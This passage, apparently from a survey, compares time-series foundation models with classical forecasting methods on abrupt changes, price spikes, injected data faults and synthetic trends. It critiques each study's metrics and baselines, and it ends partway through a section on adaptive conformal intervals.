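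The prediction intervals are stronger evidence of a failure, even when their coverage is compared with the lookup's 82% instead of the nominal 90%. In the Bay Area, Chronos-Bolt fell 27 percentage points short of the lookup and Moirai 10, but in Los Angeles Moirai fell only 1 point short, so the size of the failure depends heavily on the model and the place. The failure also isn't limited to pretrained models, since a linear regression whose intervals widen after misses covered only about 42% of Bay Area transitions in its worst result.

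Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the forecasts. When a jam is possible, the distribution of future speeds has two peaks, near 18 and 65 mph. The models' distributions had a single peak between 30 and 45 mph, where traffic rarely stays for long. Suppose the speed in an hour has a 60% chance of being 65 mph and a 40% chance of being 18 mph. A model that forecasts 40 mph, with a 90% interval from 25 to 55, will miss by either 25 or 22 mph, for an average error of 23.8 mph. The best possible point forecast, 65 mph, misses by 18.8 mph on average. The model's MAE is only about a quarter higher than the best possible one, but its interval never contains the outcome.

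Coverage alone can't confirm this explanation, because it measures only how often outcomes fall within the intervals. An interval from 15 to 66 mph would contain both outcomes whether the distribution had one peak or two. Low coverage shows that the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place, and Wang and colleagues tried several corrections to find out which problem mattered more.

The models also had much less data than the lookup, which drew on about three months from the same sensor. They had only 14 hours of context, so the input for a forecast made at 6:45 a.m. began at 4:45 p.m. the previous day and included no earlier morning rush hour. The short history may explain some of the gap in coverage. A context window of 8,192 steps, like that of the newer model t0, would hold four weeks of five-minute speeds, and the same test could give a different result.

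The test is also small. Three subsets of 50 windows each contain at most 150 different moments per dataset, and many sensors in one region record congestion at the same time. Wang and colleagues measured uncertainty by comparing the three subsets, but two subsets of 30 sensors from a pool of 50 share 18 sensors on average. The differences between subsets therefore understate how much the results might change with other days or roads.

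### Electricity price spikes

Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, scored price spikes separately. They forecast the next day's hourly prices throughout 2025 with four foundation models, with and without covariates such as load, solar power and gas prices. Each model received 2,048 hours of history, or about 12 weeks. An hour counted as a spike if its price was among the lowest or highest 5% of the year. The table shows the MAE of some of the forecasts:

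| Forecast | Covariates | All hours | Ordinary hours | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 4.11 | 3.71 | 7.69 |
| CING-LEAR | Yes | 4.20 | 3.82 | 7.62 |
| ARIMA | Yes | 4.64 | 4.18 | 8.78 |
| Chronos-2 | No | 4.70 | 4.17 | 9.50 |
| Toto 1.0 | No | 4.96 | 4.33 | 10.61 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | No | 4.97 | 4.33 | 10.71 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Yes | 4.98 | 4.51 | 9.23 |
| TSMixer | Yes | 6.62 | 6.46 | 8.13 |

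CING-LEAR, which Ezzat helped develop, is a regression designed for electricity prices. TSMixer is a neural network that Pan and Ezzat trained on three years of prices from the same market.

The average error of TimesFM 2.5 hid the effect of covariates. Its MAE over all hours was practically the same with and without them, and a Diebold-Mariano test showed no sign that they helped. But covariates reduced its error at spikes by 14% and raised it by 4% in ordinary hours. Among the 21 forecasts, TimesFM and Toto without covariates each ranked ten places lower at spikes than in ordinary hours.

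Still, the foundation model Chronos-2, when given covariates, was within 1% of CING-LEAR, the best individual model at spikes. Much of the other foundation models' weakness at spikes seems to come from missing information, since a price history alone may contain no sign that tomorrow will be unusually sunny. ARIMA beat TimesFM at spikes by 18% when TimesFM had no covariates, but only by 5% when both had them.

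Because the spike segment is defined by the actual prices, it favours forecasts that lean towards extreme prices. TSMixer, for example, was 23% better than Toto at spikes but 49% worse in ordinary hours. The segment also identifies extreme prices rather than abrupt changes. If prices fall close to zero at noon on every sunny spring day, those hours all count as spikes, even though the pattern is regular.

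Pan and Ezzat also computed the pinball loss for extreme quantiles over all hours, which avoids selecting hours by their outcome. For the 0.01 quantile, the loss was 0.163 for Chronos-2 with covariates and 0.180 for CING-LEAR, and for the 0.99 quantile it was 0.204 and 0.198. The best foundation model, Chronos-2, therefore did about as well in the tails as the specialised method, CING-LEAR. ARIMA's loss for the 0.01 quantile was 22.97. Since its median forecasts were fairly accurate, its 0.01 quantile must have been roughly 2,300 below the actual price on average, so the baseline was badly configured and outperforming it in the tails is not evidence that a model forecasts extremes well.

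Like zero-shot models, models trained on the target market have trouble with extreme prices. *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* (2026) compares several neural networks on Australian electricity prices, and all of them had much larger errors on the lowest and highest 5% of prices. TimeXer, a network that handles external variables separately, performed best. LSTM, a much older type of network, often came second for day-ahead forecasts.

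### The pandemic in New Zealand's economy

The COVID shock was certainly abrupt, and it gives a known date around which to compare forecasts. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, forecast New Zealand's GDP and three of its sectors one quarter ahead, using nothing but each series' own history. Growth in each quarter is relative to the same quarter a year earlier. They tested three sizes each of Chronos-T5 and Moirai 1.1, as well as TimeGPT-1, a commercial model from the company Nixtla. These are some of the mean absolute errors for goods-producing industries, in percentage points:

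| Forecast | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 1.19 | 11.13 | 1.71 |
| ARIMA | 1.13 | 8.73 | 4.71 |
| TimeGPT-1 | 1.02 | 9.50 | 3.85 |
| Chronos-T5, small | 1.22 | 8.30 | 2.13 |
| Moirai 1.1, base | 0.30 | 2.73 | 0.57 |

Every method's error rose roughly seven- to ninefold during the pandemic. Chronos and TimeGPT did about as well as ARIMA in those years, while Moirai's error was less than a third of ARIMA's. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that foundation models cope with volatile conditions at least as well as classical methods and recover faster, but the recovery is faster only in comparison with ARIMA. After the pandemic, repeating the last value beat both TimeGPT and the small Chronos model.

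Moirai's results are suspiciously good. Even in the calm years, its error was a quarter of the error from repeating the last value, although economic growth is hard to forecast. For quarterly GDP growth, its root mean squared error was 0.27, compared with 0.49 and 0.63 for two Reserve Bank of New Zealand models that use many economic indicators. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the foundation models may have been trained on series from the same field, and Moirai's training collection does include economic data. Data leakage or a mistake in the test seems at least as likely an explanation as a real ability to predict a lockdown from past growth rates.

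The evidence is also statistically weak. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues ran Diebold-Mariano tests of seven foundation models on four series. For the pandemic years, none of the 28 comparisons with a forecast that repeats the last value was significant at the 5% level. Some comparisons with ARIMA were significant, all in favour of Moirai, and nearly all of these involved GDP, the primary industries or goods production. But the 12 pandemic quarters belong to a single global event that affected every sector, so even a significant result would be weak evidence of how the models would perform in the next crisis.

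Part of the turmoil was also predictable, because each growth rate compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so a collapse in one quarter makes a rebound likely four quarters later. A method that anticipates such rebounds can have a low error over the three years even if it completely missed the initial shock. Separate errors for the first quarter of the shock and the quarters after it would show whether this happened. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues describe the forecasts as overshooting just after a shock, with prediction intervals that stay too wide, but leave measuring coverage to future work.

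### Spiky cloud workloads

On cloud data, foundation models have failed even where the spikes were predictable. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, tested six of them on 50 series of requests to Huawei's cloud, from four regions in China. Each series covers 30 days in five-minute steps, typically with a strong daily pattern and large spikes. The models received 520 steps of history, or 43 hours. The table gives the MASE for forecasts of the next eight hours:

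| Forecast | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal-naive | 1.88 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Linear regression | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 1.58 |
| VisionTS | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| TTM | 2.28 | 2.40 | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| Moirai, small | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Chronos, tiny | 5.62 | 4.34 | 2.81 | 2.85 |
| TimesFM | 5.75 | 5.06 | 3.47 | 2.67 |
| Mamba4Cast | 5.62 | 6.72 | 3.99 | 3.92 |

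The seasonal-naive forecast, which repeated the previous day, beat all six foundation models in every region, and also did so for 2.5-hour and 28-hour forecasts. VisionTS came closest because it, too, nearly repeated the previous day. In the first region, its forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with the seasonal-naive forecasts.

Toner and colleagues also plotted individual forecasts. In one example with a regular daily pattern, TimesFM, Chronos and Mamba4Cast missed the pattern entirely, while TTM reproduced the general shape but left out the spike. In another, Moirai made a reasonable forecast, then a chaotic one five minutes later, and a reasonable one again five minutes after that. Both cases were predictable, since copying the previous day would have worked.

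The comparison somewhat favours the seasonal-naive forecast. Toner and colleagues set its season to one day, whereas the foundation models had to infer the season from less than two full days of data. The researchers also excluded highly random series as unsuitable for forecasting and used the smallest versions of Chronos and Moirai. Even so, it is a serious failure for the foundation models to have a MASE three or four times that of the baseline.

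The scores are averages over all time steps, so it isn't clear how much of this failure occurred at the spikes. Most of the spikes were also part of a repeating pattern. The study therefore shows that several models from 2023 and 2024 were poor at continuing sharp, regular patterns from a short history, which is a different problem from adapting to a new level or allowing for a possible jump.

### Power systems and whole electricity markets

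Studies of power systems also report large zero-shot errors. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) used 2018 data to test day-ahead forecasts of solar power, wind power and electricity demand in Texas. TimesFM was the best of five zero-shot models, with average errors of 9.3% of the series' peak for solar, 8.7% for wind and 7.8% for demand. TTM was the worst, at 14.0%, 12.1% and 12.3%. Za'ter and Hodge consider all of these errors too high for running a power grid.

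After further training on data from 2017, TimesFM's errors fell to 3.7%, 3.8% and 2.8%, so a year of local data removed more than half of its zero-shot error. Short context probably contributed to the models' zero-shot errors. Za'ter and Hodge gave the models two days of five-minute values where possible, but TTM accepts only 256 steps, or 21 hours, so it never received a full day. The zero-shot test also lacked a simple reference forecast, such as repeating the previous day, so it doesn't show whether the models were worse than one. And since the scores cover whole test periods, they don't show how the models handled sudden changes in wind or cloud cover.

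The longest test on electricity prices is more favourable to some pretrained models. In *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, Lipiecki and Weron (2026) compared nine zero-shot variants with two specialised electricity-price methods. The test covered Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the European energy crisis. Only the TabPFN models beat both specialised methods consistently and significantly in all three markets. TabPFN, a foundation model for tabular data, can directly use covariates such as expected demand and renewable output. Chronos-2, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 had no such consistent advantage.

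Lipiecki and Weron also simulated a battery owner who buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. With riskier trading strategies, the owner earned the most using TabPFN's forecasts. With less risky ones, the owner earned more using one of the specialised methods, a neural network that predicts a full distribution of prices. A better average score therefore didn't always mean a more useful forecast. But the study doesn't score price spikes separately, so we can't tell from it whether errors at spikes caused the difference.

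Earlier studies that Lipiecki and Weron review had equally mixed results. Hornek and colleagues tested six foundation models on five European markets in 2024, and none was significantly better than a simple method that splits prices into a trend and several seasonal patterns. Ponyuenyong and colleagues combined foundation models with a technique designed for price spikes and reported errors up to 37% lower than those of general-purpose baselines in Singapore. But Lipiecki and Weron point out that the baselines included no methods built for electricity prices.

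### Volatile series on which foundation models did better

A benchmark from September 2026 supports the opposite view, that foundation models are more robust than statistical methods on volatile data. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2, Sundial, TimesFM and Toto on three series. One contains second-by-second vehicle counts from a junction in the Romanian city of Iași, one hourly electricity demand in Poland, and one daily prices of a fund that follows the S&P 500. The researchers chose recently collected traffic and demand data to avoid leakage. The table compares the best foundation model in each setting with ARIMA by SMAPE:

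| Series | Horizon | Best foundation model | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle counts | 10 seconds | 17% | 22% |
| Vehicle counts | 30 minutes | 28% | over 65% |
| Polish demand | 12 hours | 3.9% | 14% |
| Polish demand | 28 days | 6.4% | 19% |
| Share prices | 1 day | 0.80% | about the same |
| Share prices | 252 days | 8.3% | 9.7% |

The advantage was large for traffic and demand but small for share prices. A random walk with drift scored 0.79% for the next day's share price, slightly better than any foundation model.

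The margins are large partly because the baselines were weak. Polish demand has strong daily and weekly patterns, but the baselines did not include a seasonal-naive forecast. For the vehicle counts, the average of recent values had an error of 35% at 30 minutes, so the best foundation model beat the best simple method by 7 percentage points, not 37. That result also rests on very little data, since the traffic series lasts about two hours and the test's rules allow only two windows with a 30-minute horizon.

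Michael and colleagues found that some models' 80% prediction intervals covered far fewer than 80% of the outcomes. At 30 minutes, TimesFM's intervals covered only 7% of the vehicle counts and Moirai's covered 24%, which are 73 and 56 percentage points too low. Coverage for Chronos-2 and TiRex was never more than 6 points from 80%. On share prices, Sundial's intervals covered less than 30% of the outcomes.

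These failures appeared at long horizons or across whole series, and Michael and colleagues did not mark abrupt changes in the series. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that some recent models can forecast noisy series well and that others become badly overconfident when forecasting far ahead, but it doesn't show how any of them behave before or after a jump.

### Calibration that holds on average

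*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence on uncertainty. It tests Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2, TiRex and YingLong on six datasets against ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset. The table gives the average gap, across nine quantiles, between the share of outcomes below each quantile and that quantile's nominal level, so 0.05 means 5 percentage points.

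| Dataset | Foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Reported crimes, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

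On five of the six datasets, every foundation model was better calibrated than both baselines. The advantage doesn't depend on accurate point forecasts, since the models were well calibrated on blood glucose, where their point forecasts were poor. Adler and colleagues suggest that foundation models avoid the overconfidence common in other neural networks because their training directly rewards accurate quantiles.

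This result is compatible with the low coverage in the traffic data, because low coverage during rare transitions hardly affects the average. Both studies tested Chronos-Bolt, though in different sizes, and it could well have been reliable on average but unreliable during transitions.

Adler and colleagues also pooled all steps of a forecast when they measured calibration error. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that the pooled error is never larger than the average of the errors at each step, so pooling can make a model look better calibrated but never worse.

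The baselines' poor calibration may have helped them at abrupt changes. ARIMA was poorly calibrated mostly because its intervals were too wide. On the online reviews, they were more than four times as wide as those of most foundation models. Such intervals are wider than necessary in calm periods, but they are more likely to contain a sudden jump. So a model can be better calibrated than ARIMA on average and still have lower coverage when a series changes abruptly.

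Adler and colleagues' experiments also suggest a cause for the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found at long horizons. Many models forecast only a limited number of steps at once, and extend the forecast by treating their own predictions as observations. Feeding back only the median forecast discards the uncertainty around it. Toto instead generates many possible paths from random samples. In 256-step forecasts, this method was better calibrated than Moirai 2's, which continues the forecast separately from each predicted quantile.

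Michael and colleagues attribute Toto's good long-range intervals to the heavy-tailed distribution it predicts. But when Adler and colleagues tested the same models with different kinds of output, heavy-tailed distributions were no better calibrated than ordinary quantiles. The way a model extends its forecast seems a more likely explanation, and that is unrelated to abrupt changes in the data.

Calibration was good except on the patent data, where all seven methods were overconfident and YingLong was worse than both baselines. The models had to forecast monthly patent filings more than five years ahead, in a test period that began in 2004 and included the financial crisis. Adler and colleagues did not separate the effects of the long horizon, the trend and any breaks in the series, and they name distribution shift as a subject for future work.

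## Tests with injected faults, synthetic series and unusual trends

Possible causes of a failure can coincide in real data, as they did in the patent forecasts, but controlled tests can separate them. The tester chooses where the change starts and how large it is, and can vary one without the other. The series are also new, so no model can have memorised them during pretraining, though it may have trained on the same kind of pattern. According to *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026), for example, TimesFM's training data included about three million synthetic series built from trends, step functions and other simple components.

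Synthetic tests are less realistic because the tester also decides what happens after the change. If every jump in a test lasts, a model that allows for a one-off spike scores worse, even if allowing for one would be right in practice. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, compare such tests to laboratory experiments on a new drug, which isolate its effects before trials in living organisms show how it works under realistic conditions.

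### One jump at a chosen position

Sprangers and colleagues generated monthly series of 144 values, and then a copy of each with one lasting jump of three standard deviations. Up to the jump, the two versions are identical. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions, so the difference in MASE is the cost of the jump:

| Position of the jump | Seasonal-naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
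| 72 months before the origin | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months after the origin | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

A jump after the forecast origin raised the errors of all three methods by about the same amount, since none of them could predict it. Six months after a jump, AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, had almost fully adapted, while NHITS, whose context window holds only 18 months, had hardly begun to adapt. Without a jump, NHITS was the most accurate of the three, with a MASE of 0.72 against 0.81 for AutoETS. Six months after a jump, its MASE was 2.11, against 0.96 for AutoETS.

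Jander and colleagues tested two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, on six kinds of synthetic series, with 200 values of history and 200 to forecast. The kind closest to an abrupt change rises by 1 per step, then falls by 1 per step, reversing at a fixed interval of between 5 and 100 steps. Both models failed suddenly on this pattern, even though the noise is so small that the reversals are easy to see. The longest interval is an unfair test, however, because the history then contains only one reversal, which is little evidence that another will come exactly at the forecast origin. Both models forecast steady trends and regular oscillations well, within limits.

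Jander and colleagues also conclude that both models overestimate persistence, meaning how strongly each value depends on the one before. Part of this overestimate comes from the way persistence is measured. When a series fluctuates randomly around zero, the best point forecast is a nearly flat line, which always looks more persistent than the data.

### Four kinds of fault

The benchmark with the most alarming results for foundation models is about faulty data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, corrupt the history that a model receives and check whether it can still predict the true future. They use six datasets on electricity and weather, with 336 steps of history and 96 to forecast. They place each fault where it should do the most damage, for example near a change of trend or in a stretch that strongly affects a reference model's forecast. The table shows the median increase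 in squared error for each type:

| Fault in the history | TimesFM | Chronos | Moirai | Last value repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief shock, displaced or stretched in time | 8% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| A shock that breaks the usual relationship between variables | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A switch to a new trend, level and seasonal pattern, with blocks of missing values | 87,000% | 69,000% | 46,000% | 27,400% |
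| A sensor failure that spreads to other variables | 10,200% | 5,800% | 4,900% | 2,100% |

Foundation models are therefore almost unaffected by a brief shock in the history. The very large errors come from the two faults that change the apparent state of the system.

In all four cases, the fault affects only the history and the target stays clean, so TS-Fault is a very different test from one that uses real changes. If the last values of a series jump from 10 to 30, a forecast of 30 is right if the level has really changed and badly wrong if a sensor has failed. In TS-Fault it would always be wrong, so adapting quickly to new conditions makes a model do badly on this benchmark.

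### What a ratio of 555 means

Zhao and colleagues summarise each model's fragility as a robustness ratio:

$$r=\frac{\text{MSE with faulted history}}{\text{MSE with clean history}}$$

They compute it for each dataset and average the six results. A ratio of 1 means that the faults do no harm. They tested 21 models: four statistical methods, three linear or lightweight ones, three recurrent or convolutional networks, eight newer neural networks (most of them transformers), and the three zero-shot foundation models. These are some of the results, with one column added that leaves out the Electricity dataset:

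| Model | Clean MSE | Faulted MSE | Faulted MAE | Ratio | Ratio without Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 4.89 | 555 | 248 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 5.07 | 513 | 231 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 4.95 | 366 | 188 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 3.67 | 272 | 144 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 1.67 | 55 | 58 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 4.80 | 106 | 110 |
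| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

TimesFM had the second-lowest error on clean data, behind N-BEATS. But the three foundation models had the three worst ratios of all 21 models, and their errors also rose the most in absolute terms, by 152 to 165.

Researchers usually rescale these datasets to a standard deviation of 1, and the errors on clean data suggest that Zhao and colleagues did too. A squared error of 163 then means that the forecasts missed by about 13 standard deviations. The faults must be very large, because even the last observed value is typically about 11 standard deviations from the true future values. A simple check for implausible values would catch many of these faults before they reached the model.

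A few extreme cases also dominate the averages. The faults come in five levels of severity, and the two most severe account for 75% of TimesFM's total error. At the mildest level, its error is 12.3, almost the same as the 12.2 from repeating the last value. The Electricity dataset alone contributes 63% of TimesFM's average ratio of faulted to clean error. On that dataset, TimesFM's ratio is 2,090 and the ratio for repeating the last value is 85, mainly because their clean errors are about 0.1 and 2. Their faulted errors are much closer, at 214 and 171. Like the ratio of errors at changes to errors in calm periods, this ratio makes a model look worse for being more accurate under normal conditions.

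So the benchmark has the same averaging problem it was meant to solve. Without Electricity, the foundation models still have the worst ratios, but the ratios are only about half as high. The foundation models are only 2% to 6% worse than repeating the last value when measured by mean absolute error, which gives extreme misses less weight. Zhao and colleagues recognise the problem and rank robustness by each model's median percentage increase instead. TimesFM ranks 18th by that measure, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th, while iTransformer ranks last.

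Their finding that models with better clean accuracy are less robust (a rank correlation of −0.54) has a similar weakness. The percentage increase in error is calculated relative to the clean error, so it tends to be larger for accurate models even if faults affect all models equally. When Zhao and colleagues compared the clean and faulted rankings directly, the correlations for the two damaging faults were 0.03 and 0.06. Clean accuracy therefore did not predict better or worse performance under these faults.

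The ratio can also favor a model that ignores its input. A model that always predicts the long-run average has a perfect ratio of 1. The LSTM's ratio is close to 1, perhaps because its internal values are bounded, so it can't easily produce forecasts far outside the range of its training data. This limit protects it from a broken sensor, but would also stop it from following a real jump of ten standard deviations.

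Zhao and colleagues suspect that foundation models rely too heavily on patterns learned in pretraining. This seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the simplest baseline, repeating the last value, involves no pretraining and its faulted error is about four fifths of the foundation models'. Most of their error therefore seems to come from basing forecasts on the faulted history. Bishi and colleagues' proof about window normalisation supports this, since a model that normalises its input carries a shift of the whole window over into its forecast. The remaining fifth may come from extending the false trend that the regime fault introduces.

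### Trends that should be easy

SimpleTimeBench tests whether models follow a clear history, whereas TS-Fault penalises them for following a misleading one. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it from 28 simple processes, including straight lines, exponential growth, staircases, waves, random noise and random walks. Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai received 208 values of each series and forecast the next 48.

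To detect excessive caution, the benchmark measures how often a forecast misses in the direction of the historical mean $\bar y$:

$$\text{bias ratio}=P\big(\operatorname{sign}(y_t-\bar y)=\operatorname{sign}(y_t-\hat y_t)\big)$$

If the mean is 50 and the true value is 100, any forecast below 100 counts as biased towards the mean. The ideal share of such forecasts is 0.5, with misses equally common in both directions. On trends and periodic series, the average share was 0.69 for Chronos-2, 0.66 for Toto and 0.80 for Moirai.

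The ratio counts only the direction of a miss, so a forecast of 99.9 counts the same as one of 55. The results for Chronos-2 show how misleading this can be:

| Series | Bias ratio | Error relative to forecasting the historical mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Exponential growth | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Sawtooth wave | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Wave that fades out | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Wave with changing frequency | 0.87 | 1.06 |

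Chronos-2 has its worst bias ratio on straight lines, even though it forecasts them almost perfectly. It also forecasts sawtooth waves very well, although they drop sharply in every cycle, so it can handle abrupt changes that recur regularly. It fails most clearly on waves whose frequency changes, where it does slightly worse than a constant forecast.

Chronos-2 partly fails on exponential growth. The true series moved 1.90 times as much per step as the forecast, so the model predicted only about half of the growth. Its error was still 63% lower than the error from repeating the last value. Ghoroghchian and colleagues present the 1.90 as an average over all trends and periodic series, but it equals their result for exponential series alone. The ratio for sawtooth waves is 1.00, so Chronos-2 does not smooth all series this way.

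One of the random processes resembles an unforeseeable jump, because the series stays at one level and then moves to another. On this process, Chronos-2's error was 14% higher than the error from repeating the last value, and the errors of Moirai and Toto were 4% higher. Hedging makes the models slightly less accurate, but they don't fail badly.

### Leading indicators and fine-tuning

Sometimes a change appears in another series before it appears in the target. In SimpleTimeBench, this second series is an exact copy of the target that runs 48 steps ahead, so it contains every value in the forecast period. Chronos-2 made almost no use of it. On random walks, adding the copy reduced the model's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value.

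Results on real data were similar. On the Delaware River, a rise in flow upstream reaches a second gauge about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream gauge's readings lowered Chronos-2's MASE by 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. It lowered the MASE of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters trained on the river's data, by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69. The two models then had about the same average error, but DLinear followed the largest surge much more closely, while Chronos-2's forecast was late and too flat.

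Users can work around this weakness when they know the delay. Chronos-2 reproduced random walks almost perfectly when it received their future values as a covariate for the forecast period. A user can therefore shift the upstream measurements forward by 14 hours and enter them as known future values, so that the model does not have to infer the delay.

Adding a second series often made Moirai's and Toto's forecasts much worse. On random walks, their errors rose from about 1.1 times to nearly 5 times the error of repeating the last value, even when the second series was unrelated. The two models' results are suspiciously alike, and their errors hardly changed when the series were symmetric noise around a common mean. Accidentally scoring the forecast of the wrong series would produce the same pattern, so these results need checking.

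Ghoroghchian and colleagues then trained Chronos-2 further to see which weaknesses were permanent:

- **Exponential growth.** Training on exponential series improved three measures of accuracy and growth by more than 50%. Normalising the input therefore doesn't make such growth impossible to forecast.
- **Leading indicators.** Training on random series with a leading copy reduced the error relative to simple baselines by a median of about 24%. However, that error rose by 14% on noise with very extreme outliers and by 3% on isolated impulses.
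- **Everything at once.** Training on the whole benchmark reduced the same relative error by a median of only 1.4%, and the model still made little use of leading indicators.

They take the last result as a sign of a basic limit in the architecture. But the same architecture learned exponential growth well on its own and leading indicators to some extent, so the cause could also be how they mixed or optimised the tasks.

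### Real series with strong and weak trends

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, looked at trends in 36 real series from 19 public datasets. He separated each series into a trend $T_t$, a seasonal pattern and a remainder $R_t$, and measured the strength of the trend as

$$F_T=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(T_t+R_t)}\right)$$

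If the trend has a variance of 9 and the remainder 1, and they are uncorrelated, $F_T$ is 0.9. Cherif split the series at the median, 0.816, and forecast each from eight origins. The table gives the average MASE:

| Forecast | Weaker trends | Stronger trends |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Chronos-T5, small | 1.05 | 1.46 |
| Theta | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| Seasonal-naive | 1.13 | 1.74 |
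| ETS | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| Last value plus average past slope | 2.27 | 2.05 |

Chronos-Bolt had the lowest average error in both halves. It won on 78% of the series with weaker trends but only 44% of those with stronger trends, where its lead over ETS was not statistically significant. ETS did best on some very regular series, such as monthly milk production, where its MASE was 0.46 against 0.74.

Cherif recommends choosing the model by trend strength, but the evidence is weak. With 18 series in each half, the win rates correspond to 14 and 8 wins, and the difference is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.09, Fisher's exact test). Much of ETS's poor average on weaker trends comes from two datasets, where its MASE was 5.7 and 6.9. An automatic selection rule did no better than always using the foundation model when Cherif tested it on datasets it had not been fitted to. The datasets are also old and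 public, so Chronos may have been trained on some of them.

A series can have a strong trend by this measure and still be hard to predict. The exchange-rate data have an $F_T$ of 0.994, but no method could forecast them well. A lasting jump can also produce a high value, because the estimated trend follows the series to its new level.

To find the mechanism, Cherif generated series with known trends and divided the slope of each forecast by the true slope, so that 1 is ideal and 0 means a flat line:

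| True trend | ETS | Theta | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Rising but flattening out | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| Exponential | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Chronos-Bolt shrinks trends towards a flat line. Cherif argues that this explains both halves of the result, since shrinkage helps when an apparent trend is mostly noise and hurts when the trend is real and continues. The explanation is plausible, but shrinkage isn't necessarily a defect. If a series has been rising by 1 per step, and half of all such rises stop at the forecast origin while the rest continue, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error rises by 0.5 per step. In Cherif's synthetic series, the trend always continues, so any shrinkage counts as a mistake.

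### When following the recent past is right

Chronos models underestimated exponential growth in both SimpleTimeBench and Cherif's experiment. The results differed for straight lines. Chronos-2 continued them almost perfectly in SimpleTimeBench, while the small Chronos-Bolt predicted only 80% of the slope in Cherif's experiment. Chronos-2 is newer and may be better, but Cherif's series also contained noise and a seasonal pattern, which make a slope harder to recognise.

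TS-Fault measures something else. The tests reward different reactions to what a model has just seen:

| Test | What the history shows | What happens next | What scores badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Fault, regime fault | A new level and trend | The old behaviour continues | Following the change |
| SynForecast, jump before the origin | A new level | The new level lasts | Returning to the old level |
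| SimpleTimeBench, exponential series | Accelerating growth | Growth continues | Flattening out |
| Cherif's synthetic trends | A trend with noise | The trend continues | Flattening out |

The foundation models followed recent values too closely in TS-Fault and not closely enough on exponential series, so these failures can't be combined into one general inability to handle change. A model that gave recent values less weight could do better on TS-Fault, but it would do worse on the other three tests.

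## What attempted corrections reveal about the cause

Researchers have tried to correct several of these failures, and each attempt also tests an explanation. The prediction intervals may be too narrow, the predicted distribution may have the wrong shape, the model may lack information about the change, or it may not have been trained on the regime that follows. If a correction that changes only one of these things works, that explanation becomes more likely, but most of the corrections tried so far change several things at once.

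### Wider intervals after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that adjusts the width of intervals as outcomes arrive. At step $t$, the interval reaches as far from the forecast as the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the model's past errors. After each outcome, the method updates $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

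Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses the user accepts, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. For 90% intervals, $\alpha$ and the starting value $\alpha_1$ are both 0.1. The table shows the coverage that the next interval aims for after each of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Next target, $\gamma=0.005$ | Next target, $\gamma=0.05$ |
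|---|---|---|
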